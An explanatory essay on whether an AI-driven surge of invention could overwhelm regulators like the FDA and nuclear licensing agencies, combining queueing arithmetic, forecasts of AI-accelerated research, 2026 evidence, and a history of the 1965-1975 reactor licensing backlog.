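# Could an AI-driven surge of invention overwhelm regulators?

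## What regulators do with new inventions, and what it means to overwhelm them

Product regulation is how a government decides whether a new drug, machine, chemical or power plant may reach the public, and on what terms. In the United States, specialist agencies do much of this work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Patent and Trademark Office examines patent applications. An agency's review capacity is the number of applications it can assess properly in a year with its staff, money and tools. Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to produce decades' worth of discoveries in a few years. If that happens, applications could arrive much faster than these agencies can assess them.

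How much that would matter depends on how the government regulates the product. Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until an agency has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. New medicines, pesticides, aircraft designs and the riskiest medical devices need this approval. Licensing also requires permission in advance, but the permission is for a particular operator or site, and the agency can suspend it later. Reactors, hydroelectric dams, airlines and radio stations need licences, and ten reactors of the same design on ten sites can need ten separate licences.

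Most products go through neither. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and officials then test a sample of cars and can order recalls. Regulators oversee workplace machinery through a similar mix of published standards and inspection. Furniture, kitchen tools and most software go on sale without any official checking them first, and the main legal control is liability after someone gets hurt, usually through a suit for damages. The categories overlap, since a drug company with an approved drug still faces factory inspections and lawsuits.

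Only approval and licensing make a product wait for an official. When there are too few car inspectors, fewer cars get tested, but new cars still reach the road. When courts have too many cases, injured people wait longer for compensation, while the product stays on sale. An inventor can also sell a device without a patent, which only gives the right to stop others from copying it. But an examiner has to read each application before the office can grant that right, so patent offices have queues too.

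### The arithmetic of a queue

The simplest model of a queue assumes that applications arrive at random, that review times also vary at random, and that one team reviews applications in the order they arrive. Here *a* is the average number of arrivals a year and *c* is the yearly capacity. In a steady state, the office goes from *n* applications to *n* + 1 as often as it goes back, so the chance of holding *n* + 1 applications is *a/c* times the chance of holding *n*. Averaging over all values of *n* gives a mean of *a*/(*c* − *a*) applications in the office. Dividing by *a* gives an average time from receipt to decision of 1/(*c* − *a*) years.

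For an agency that can decide 60 applications a year, the formula gives:

| Applications a year | Average time in the system | Average number of files in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 years (12 days) | 1 |
| 50 | 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 5 |
| 57 | 0.33 years (4 months) | 19 |
| 59 | 1 year | 59 |

When arrivals rise by 14%, from 50 to 57, the time more than triples. This happens because reviewers can't use the idle hours of a slow week to review applications that haven't arrived yet, and an agency running near capacity has almost no spare time to clear the backlog when many arrive together. Real agencies have many teams, and a drug application takes months to read, so these figures are a guide to how delays grow as an agency nears capacity but would be a poor forecast of any one agency's delays.

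When applications arrive faster than the agency can review them, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog (applications received but not yet decided) grows each year by the difference. With 100 arrivals a year and a capacity of 60, it grows by 40 a year. After three years it holds 120 applications, and a new one waits two years for review. Even if arrivals then drop back to 50 a year, the agency can reduce the backlog by only ten a year, so clearing it takes twelve years.

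Applications that are sent back for another review also use up capacity. In the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), a record of hearings on drug regulation, the FDA official who signed off on new drug applications estimated the flow at five to eight a month. More than half went back to the reviewers because of some problem. Suppose that half of 50 applications return once, and that each return takes two-fifths as much work as a first review. The 50 applications then take as much work as 60 first reviews, which fills the whole capacity of 60.

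### Four ways to fail

The most obvious failure is a backlog. For example, a small company might file for approval of a good new antibiotic in the third year of the surge just described. If the wait for a reviewer is two years, the company could run out of money in the second and abandon the drug, even though nobody at the agency made a mistake.

The head of the agency could instead order the staff to decide all 100 files each year. Each file would then get a thinner review, with 60% of the attention it used to get. Reviewers might stop re-running the companies' statistics, for example, and approve a drug that damages the liver because only a re-analysis would have revealed the damage. Thinner review is hard to spot from outside because the agency can still report that it has no backlog.

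Bypass means that products reach users without the usual review, through exemptions, emergency powers, other countries or evasion. For example, a clinic across the border might sell the stalled antibiotic to anyone who flies in. American patients with serious conditions have already travelled abroad for medicines they could not get at home, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, an advocacy paper.

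Use that regulators haven't approved can also influence their later decisions. In April 1973 an FDA advisory committee voted four to one to allow a mention of angina, a form of chest pain, on the label of propranolol, a drug already on the market. According to the committee's minutes, reprinted in the U.S. Senate record, one reason was how widely physicians were already using the drug for angina. Julia Apter, the dissenter, objected that the committee had received no more evidence, only pressure from those physicians. The decision may well have been right, since the FDA's drug director later counted 13 adequate trials in the file.

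More staff cannot fix the remaining failure, rule mismatch, because the existing rules were written for a different kind of product. For example, if a rule requires two trials of the same formula, and a company's software composes a new formula for each patient, extra reviewers could not complete the company's file.

Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, explains where such mismatches come from by separating three effects of technology on law. Technology can make a rule easier or harder to break or enforce, which is close to bypass. It can also change the facts that justified the rule or the facts that the rule took for granted, and either change can make the rule no longer fit.

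Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, used a ban on vehicles in a park to illustrate the problem. The ban would cover a hypothetical "bubble car" that makes no noise and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but it might not cover a noisy "hover car" that flies overhead. A careful drafter can specify in advance whether bicycles count as vehicles, but can't do the same for things nobody has imagined yet.

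### Two kinds of wrong decision

An agency that must approve or reject products can err by approving a harmful one or blocking a good one. A stricter standard reduces harmful approvals but blocks more good products, and a looser one does the reverse. No standard avoids both errors because, as an article in the Cato Institute's archive put it, no drug powerful enough to be useful is perfectly safe. To reduce both at once, an agency needs better evidence or more time for each application, and a surge leaves it less time. A backlog also blocks good products while they wait for a decision.

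The public notices harmful approvals much more readily than harmful delays. An injured patient can usually name the drug, but a patient who dies while a medicine is still under review may never have heard of it, and the family has no doctor or company to blame. American drug law reflects this. Congress passed the 1938 statute after companies had sold potentially poisonous drugs without proper testing, and the 1962 amendments after thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, caused birth defects. Reason's *Regulations That Are Killing Us*, a critical account of both laws, adds that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market.

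Blocked products do have advocates, but their evidence is statistical and open to dispute. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1974 that the 1962 amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by about 60%, and the Heritage Foundation paper repeats his figure. That same year, the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told the U.S. Senate that new drug introductions had fallen to between a third and a quarter of their 1950s rate, but that the fall began before 1962 and happened in other countries too. He added that drugs offering a modest or major advance had kept arriving at a fairly steady rate.

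Schmidt's staff had also reviewed the medicines sold abroad but not in the United States. The only breakthrough they found without an equally effective American alternative was a treatment for a bone disease. Because the FDA was assessing its own record, this finding should carry less weight than an outside count. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's audit office, was more critical. It found that approval took 20 months on average, including 17 months with the FDA, and that other countries had approved some important drugs sooner.

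The same hearings show that an agency faces pressure from both sides. On the first day, FDA reviewers complained that their superiors had overruled them in favour of drugs the reviewers thought unproven or unsafe. On the second day, drug company executives complained that useful medicines were stuck in review. Senator Edward Kennedy, who was chairing, told the executives that after the previous day's testimony, perhaps the FDA should return to its earlier caution.

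### Does the law fall behind?

Writers on technology and law have worried less about the number of files than about how slowly the rules change. They call this the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes the gap as growing and forcing governments to rethink how they regulate many sectors. The best-known formulation is from Larry Downes's book *The Laws of Disruption*, quoted in *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011): "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

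The claim that law lags behind technology is catchy but imprecise, since there is no standard unit for how fast law changes. Some individual cases of lag are clear, though. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in test animals. Later tests found that a large share of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the ban until 1996.

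Part of the delay is procedural. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how American rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it and use guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. So an agency may know that a rule is outdated and still take years to replace it.

Even a legislature that moved quickly would face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, when society could still control it, people do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know little early on because young technologies are still changing and their effects become evident only once people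 deploy them at scale.

Pre-market approval partly addresses this dilemma by requiring a company to produce some of the knowledge before the product spreads, but a trial on a few thousand people will miss a rare harm. Faster adoption would worsen the problem by leaving less time between the first warning signs and the point at which a product is hard to withdraw. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring choices that society can correct later. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one made up of a few very large ones.

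The most useful objection to all this is that the law often doesn't need to change when a new invention appears. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observed that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Her later article gives the electric can opener as an example of an invention that required no change to the law. When a new device does raise a legal doubt, courts can often settle it by analogy. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex took effect, and it chose the existing rule for telephone calls over the one for letters. Dickinson goes further and argues that the general law of injury, contract and crime can already handle AI, and that special statutes mostly protect incumbents and become outdated.

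The objection seems largely right where liability after harm is the main control. It is also a good reason not to call every novelty a rule mismatch. But it does not address the backlog of products awaiting review. If companies submitted 100 new blood-pressure pills in a year and all of them fit the existing rules, an agency that could review only 60 would still end the year 40 behind.

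## The forecast of a century of progress in a decade, and what it implies for regulators

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case that AI could cause a surge of invention. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect an intelligence explosion, meaning a very rapid rise in AI ability that comes largely from AI doing AI research. A technology explosion would follow, in which AI research labour drives a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across society.

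To show how fast this would be, they replay the years since 1925 at ten times the speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929.

### Counting AI researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their argument with research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. To compare AI with humans, they measure its research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could contribute as much.

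"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", published in early 2025, estimated that developers were using 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their leading models, while better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these trends increased the effective computing power used in training more than tenfold a year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about as fast, and the hardware available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. With running costs falling tenfold and hardware growing 2.5-fold, companies could run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year. That is an annual increase of 2,400%, about 600 times the 4% growth rate of human research effort.

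As long as AI does only a small part of research, this growth hardly affects the total. It starts to matter at what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, when AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. They consider parity likely within two decades and possible well within one. As evidence, they cite a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best models took 18 months to go from little better than guessing to outscoring experts. They concede that such tests are much tidier than real research, where people must choose what to work on and may wait days for an experiment to finish.

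They then estimate how much each input would grow in the ten years after parity:

| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | No growth | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing used to run models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative case assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from getting bigger and that other progress slows by about 30%. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year. (A later passage in the paper gives the lower total as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the table, but the argument needs only a small fraction of either figure.)

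The aggressive case also depends on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the software it runs on and each improvement speeds up the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this a roughly even chance. Most inventions that help researchers don't set off such a loop. Xerox's 1959 photocopier, for example, saved its engineers trips to the library and so must have slightly sped up work on the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, many times in a row.

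### Turning effort into technology

More researchers do not produce proportionally more technology, for two reasons. People find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work, which economists call "fishing out". Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate each other's efforts, which is called "stepping on toes". A hundredfold increase in research effort might speed up research only about 30-fold.

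In their notes, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine both effects in one formula:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is 0.75 and represents stepping on toes, so 100 times the research effort has only about 30 times the effect (100^0.75 ≈ 30). The exponent *β* is 2.4 and represents fishing out. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues covering 1930 to 2015.

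For technology to grow at a constant rate, *S*^0.75 must grow as fast as *A*^2.4, so technology grows 0.75/2.4 times as fast as research effort. With effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year and reaches about 3.5 times its initial level after a century.

Fitting that century into a decade takes a growth rate ten times as high, or 12.5% a year. To reach that rate at once, *S*^0.75 must rise tenfold, so *S* must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To stay there despite fishing out, effort must then grow by 40% a year, or another factor of 29 over ten years. Altogether, effort must rise by a factor of about 620. If it rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year.

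MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that even in the conservative case, a ten-million-fold rise in effort would multiply the level of technology by about 50. That is equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the present rate, far more than the century in the forecast.

### Research that has to wait for experiments

The formula includes only thinking, but researchers also need laboratories, equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a second version, *S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is thinking, *P* is physical labour and equipment, and 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If *P* doesn't grow, thinking has to jump 80-fold at the start and then grow by 57% a year, which is about a 7,400-fold increase over the decade. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below ten million-fold.

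This version assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for missing experiments. The forecasters give some reasons to think it often can: AI could re-analyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the rest. But doctors can't find out whether a pill damages the liver after two years of use until people have taken it for two years.

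In a further note, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace the power of *S* with a logarithm. Each tenfold rise in effort then adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold rise takes growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times the starting rate. Effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so growth averages about seven times the starting rate, or 70 years of progress in ten. This estimate does not account for fishing out. They admit that on this version the case for a full century "no longer seems clear".

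Nobody has seen research effort grow a thousandfold in a decade, let alone ten million-fold, so we can't tell from history which version is right. The forecast of a century of progress is best treated as the output of one plausible formula, extrapolated far beyond the data behind it. But a regulator could fall behind with much less growth. The agency in the earlier example, which could process 60 applications a year, fell behind when arrivals doubled from 50 to 100.

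### Why agencies would not speed up too

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to accelerate while people go on thinking, talking and learning at the same speed, and while many institutions keep to fixed schedules. They compare this to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything in society sped up equally, regulators would have no new problem, because they would also make decisions ten times as fast.

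Haste can also change what people decide. In the tenfold replay, the whole Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

Many parts of a regulator's schedule, such as public comment periods, annual budget cycles and the years it takes to train a reviewer, would be no shorter with better technology. If the agency that can review 60 applications a year received 500 instead of 50, it would end the first year with 440 unreviewed applications, more than seven years' work.

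An agency could use AI to read the files. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help decision-makers significantly, but they still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit the pace of decisions. They noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models, even though the public could.

### From more technology to more applications

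Ten times as much technological progress would not necessarily bring regulators ten times as many applications. The forecast averages progress over all fields, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say it could come true even if medicine made no progress, because mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy work such as computational biology could supply enough progress on their own. They expect drug development to speed up less, since researchers there depend on slow experiments.

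If the century of progress came mainly from those fields, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission might see little extra work, because most software needs no approval and theorems can be published without a licence. The patent office would be more exposed, because an inventor can apply for a patent without first running a trial or building a factory.

For regulators to face a flood of drug or reactor applications, AI would therefore also have to speed up discovery in a field with pre-market approval or licensing. Companies would then have to test the results and secure financing quickly enough for the applications to arrive together.

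MacAskill and Moorhouse supply part of this premise for power plants and factories. They expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and the factories and power plants to support them, until industrial output doubles every few years or even months. They think it would start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first robots. But they are estimating how fast machines could build, and an American reactor still needs a licence, however fast it can be built.

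### Three accounts of AI and medicine

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (excerpted with annotations in *From Machines of Loving Grace*). He was "very skeptical" that a hundred years of progress could fit into one. He accepted that clinical trials are slow, but attributed much of the delay to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a large, careful trial. On this view, much better drugs would get through trials faster.

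Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a response to an interview with Amodei, distinguishes a drug's chance of success from the time its trial takes. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail. Most AI work in biology aims to lower that figure, but a lower failure rate would not by itself make trials faster. AI also has to learn from human data, especially small early studies, so it can't get far ahead of the trials.

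AI could create a growing backlog without shortening any trials, by raising the share of drugs that succeed. Suppose that companies start trials of 500 drugs a year and 10% succeed, so an agency that can review 60 applications a year receives 50. If AI doubles the success rate, the agency receives 100 applications a year from then on, and its backlog grows by 40 a year.

Shorter trials would instead cause a temporary surge in applications. The average drug now spends 9.1 years in trials, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). If new trials took five years instead of nine, drugs from the old and new trials would reach the agency together for four years, at a rate of 100 a year, before the flow dropped back to 50. An agency able to review 60 a year would be left with a backlog of 160, which would take 16 years to clear at ten a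 year.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, was more pessimistic about the FDA. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* quotes his scenario, in which one company discovers ten "computationally validated" drugs in a week, probably towards the end of this decade. In it, Americans get none of the benefit because the FDA's backlog is at a record high. A prominent startup threatens to move somewhere friendlier, such as the United Arab Emirates, and may do so. Ball expects the FDA to eventually clear the backlog in a way that many people, and nearly everyone in the party out of power, will consider reckless.

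A backlog could plausibly lead first to threats to bypass the regulator and then perhaps to thinner review, but the timing looks too early. A drug that a computer has validated still has to go through trials, so ten discoveries in one week would add nothing to that week's queue for approval. They might lengthen the queue for permission to begin human trials, which American companies also need from the FDA. A record approval backlog by 2030 would require either that many AI-designed drugs are already well into trials or that the FDA starts accepting computer evidence in place of trials. In May 2026, the headline of Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) still described the first approval of an AI-designed drug as a future event.

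The economist Alex Tabarrok, replying to Ball on Marginal Revolution, expected AI to help sooner by finding new uses for old drugs. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, American doctors may prescribe it for any other. When a large trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped some Covid-19 patients, doctors began prescribing it within hours. Tabarrok thinks that if doctors had waited for new FDA trials, about a million people would probably have died. AI could find many more such uses among the thousands of approved drugs, and doctors could prescribe the drugs for those uses without new FDA approval.

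This is a legal form of bypass, and it could relieve some of the pressure on regulators. But the evidence for dexamethasone came from a randomised trial, in which patients are assigned at random to get the drug or not. The example supports letting doctors act on good trial results before an agency has reviewed them, but not skipping the trial.

Tabarrok agreed with Ball that AI-designed drugs will strain the FDA. He expects competition from other regulators, above all in China, which has streamlined its approvals and now produces more new drugs than Europe. He also thinks randomised trials will become less useful. Researchers first split breast cancer into four types and now recognise ten, so a doctor may learn little about any one patient from an average result across all patients. He argues that as knowledge improves, medicine should become more like car repair, where a mechanic who has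 diagnosed the fault simply fixes it.

If he is right, the FDA faces a rule mismatch that hiring more reviewers would not solve. But the comparison with mechanics is premature. Engineers designed the car and can look up how it works, while about nine in ten drug candidates still fail in people after years of laboratory work suggested they would succeed.

### What happened in 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures date from early 2025. The best new evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training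 compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

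Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set by its own safety policy. A few days earlier, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's result makes the software feedback loop more likely than it looked in 2025, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the result doesn't show that the loop will sustain itself, because the acceleration could still fade out after a single doubling of speed. It also covers only software research at one company, where experiments run on computers and don't require recruiting patients.

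Broader measures also show fast progress, though opinions differ on how fast. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written after METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that AI's contribution to research was several months ahead of the scenario.

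Most other forecasters had expected less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

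The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

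Mathematicians don't need laboratories, volunteers or permits, and computers can check many proofs. Mathematics therefore gives some idea of what AI-driven discovery looks like when experiments and regulators can't slow it down. Medicine looks very different, and as of May, no AI-designed drug had yet been approved. This difference fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation of an uneven speed-up, but it doesn't show how much of the gap regulators cause. Even without the FDA, a company would need years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

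### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an invention changes little until people reorganise their work around it. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have to satisfy safety rules.

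They also argue that AI's benchmark scores are a poor measure of its usefulness in real work. If they are right, the surge in mathematics is a poor guide to drug development, where a company may spend years and a lot of money before learning whether its answer was correct.

Todd's figures partly support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December, so customers were adopting AI faster than predicted. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share. There have been no large effects on economic output or employment so far, as Todd and most other forecasters expected.

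The evidence so far therefore better supports slow diffusion through the whole economy, but this should only partly reassure regulators, because the number of applications they receive depends on a small group of applicants. If 20 drug companies learned to use AI well, they could double the FDA's workload while most offices and shops carried on as before.

The argument is also partly circular. Narayanan and Kapoor count safety rules among the things that will slow AI down. Approval rules do this by making products wait, which is how backlogs build up. So slow diffusion caused by regulation can't be used to show that regulators will have little to do.

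### Whether regulation would hold or break

A surge of invention could lead to either of two opposite outcomes. Agencies might keep their standards and make products wait, so that the technology explosion reaches the public slowly. Or regulation might break down as agencies cut corners, governments grant exemptions and companies go elsewhere. In Ball's scenario, the FDA keeps its standards for some years and then gives way. The surge might also never reach the FDA, if most AI-designed drugs failed in trials or their makers ran out of money first.

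In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems can build a robot economy without the usual regulatory procedures. Regulators in these zones would have no backlog because builders would not need to apply for approval.

Waiting times alone would not show which prediction was coming true. If regulation were holding up, waits would lengthen while reviewers examined each application as closely as before. If it were breaking down, waits might well get shorter. The signs of breakdown would be less scrutiny of each application, more exemptions, and more patients using products that only a foreign agency had approved.

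The outcome probably depends on how much people think they lose by waiting. Epstein and Niazi (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, want patients to get lifesaving treatments sooner, but with strong evidence that the speed has not reduced their trust. That position is easy to defend while the public doesn't know about the delayed drugs. It would be much harder to defend if a treatment for Alzheimer's disease were on sale in Shanghai and American families could read about the patients taking it. The public usually notices harmful approvals more than harmful delays, but that could then reverse.

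This kind of pressure would affect some regulators much more than others. An American who can't get a drug at home can fly to Abu Dhabi to take it, but an American city can't get its electricity from a reactor there. A surge of invention could therefore cause drug regulation to fail while reactor licensing continued to work.

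## Reactor licensing in the order boom of 1965 to 1975

In the late 1960s, American electricity companies ordered dozens of nuclear plants within a few years, most of them far larger than any plant then running. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency responsible for licensing them, was not ready for the number or size of the plants.

The AEC also had conflicting jobs. Under a 1954 law it made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and protected the public from its hazards. One commissioner feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation" (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history). In 1964, only 339 of the agency's roughly 7,000 employees worked on regulation (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners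 spent about a sixth of their time on it.

A company needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. It could apply for the construction permit before finishing the design, and the AEC required only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant safely. The company later submitted the final design and applied for the operating licence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a committee of outside experts, also reviewed every application, and a three-member licensing board held a public hearing before each construction permit.

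### The boom in orders

The boom began with a price war. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Worries about smoke from coal plants also helped sales. So did new connections between power companies, which let the owner of a very large plant sell its spare electricity.

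| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

These figures come from Walker. The later official history gives only four orders for 1965, but the earlier book names the manufacturers of all seven.

The reactors were also getting bigger. Engineers had run only units of about 200 megawatts or less, while companies were ordering units of 800 and then 1,000. By the time Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

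The boom was a surge in orders more than in invention, since the manufacturers were mostly enlarging a type of reactor they already sold. Even so, the AEC struggled with both the number of applications and their novelty. An AI-driven surge might bring much stranger designs.

### The backlog

Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. Each employee therefore had almost five times as much work (7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7). According to Walker and Wellock, the average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year to more than 18 months.

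The wait grew less than might be expected from those workloads, partly because the AEC assigned many of its new staff to reviewing reactor applications. It had 32 engineers doing this work in 1964 and more than twice as many by the end of 1967. It could also postpone difficult questions until the operating licence stage. But from 1968 Presidents Johnson and Nixon limited federal hiring, and the regulatory staff almost stopped growing. Seaborg appealed to Nixon in person for more reviewers in 1969, with little success.

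*Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, a doctoral thesis (Cohen, 1979), covers 116 reactors for which companies applied between 1966 and 1974, counting reactors that shared a site and an identical history only once. The last column below estimates the backlog in each year by subtracting permits from applications. This estimate leaves out applications from before 1966 and counts withdrawn applications as still waiting.

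| Year | Applications | Construction permits issued | Undecided at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1967 | 22 | 7 | 24 |
| 1968 | 11 | 20 | 15 |
| 1969 | 11 | 8 | 18 |
| 1970 | 15 | 8 | 25 |
| 1971 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| 1972 | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| 1973 | 19 | 11 | 31 |
| 1974 | 18 | 17 | 32 |

The AEC coped fairly well with the first wave, issuing 20 permits in 1968 and cutting the backlog by more than a third. The backlog then grew again, although companies were filing fewer applications than in 1967. In 1971 only six applications arrived, but the backlog still grew because the AEC issued only four permits. The number of applications therefore can't fully explain the backlog, and the agency was also taking longer over each one.

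In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked a seven-member panel, drawn mostly from the nuclear industry and its consultants, how to simplify licensing. The panel wanted to cut the time for a construction permit from at least a year to about six months. It proposed that outside experts examine only the applications that interested or worried them, a loose form of triage. It also wanted licensing boards to stop repeating earlier technical reviews. The AEC accepted this last idea for uncontested cases but only discouraged repeat reviews in contested ones.

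Peter Morris, who ran reactor licensing, partly blamed the applicants. He told an industry meeting in 1967 that his staff could issue an uncontested permit within seven months if it received a "perfect application", but that it never did. Applications were usually incomplete or had technical faults, so the staff had to ask for more information.

### Reactors larger than anyone had run

The hardest question was what would happen if a large reactor lost its cooling water. The radioactive material in a reactor's fuel continues to give off heat after the reactor shuts down. If a big pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel unless an emergency system quickly pumps in more water.

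With small reactors, experts were confident that even melted fuel would stay inside the containment building, the steel or concrete shell around the reactor. Larger reactors produced more heat after shutdown, and the manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Melted fuel might burn through the reactor's steel vessel and then through the concrete floor. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be moving down into the earth, as if toward China.

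The committee of outside experts pressed the point in 1966, while reviewing a third reactor at Dresden, Illinois, and a second at Indian Point, New York. It had expected the Dresden review to be easy because the AEC had already approved an identical reactor there. But neither manufacturer could show that its plant would contain a melted core. The committee approved both reactors after the manufacturers improved the emergency cooling. It also drafted a letter urging research into designs that could survive a meltdown. The AEC feared the letter would alarm the public and hurt the industry, so the committee held it back at the AEC's request while a task force studied the problem.

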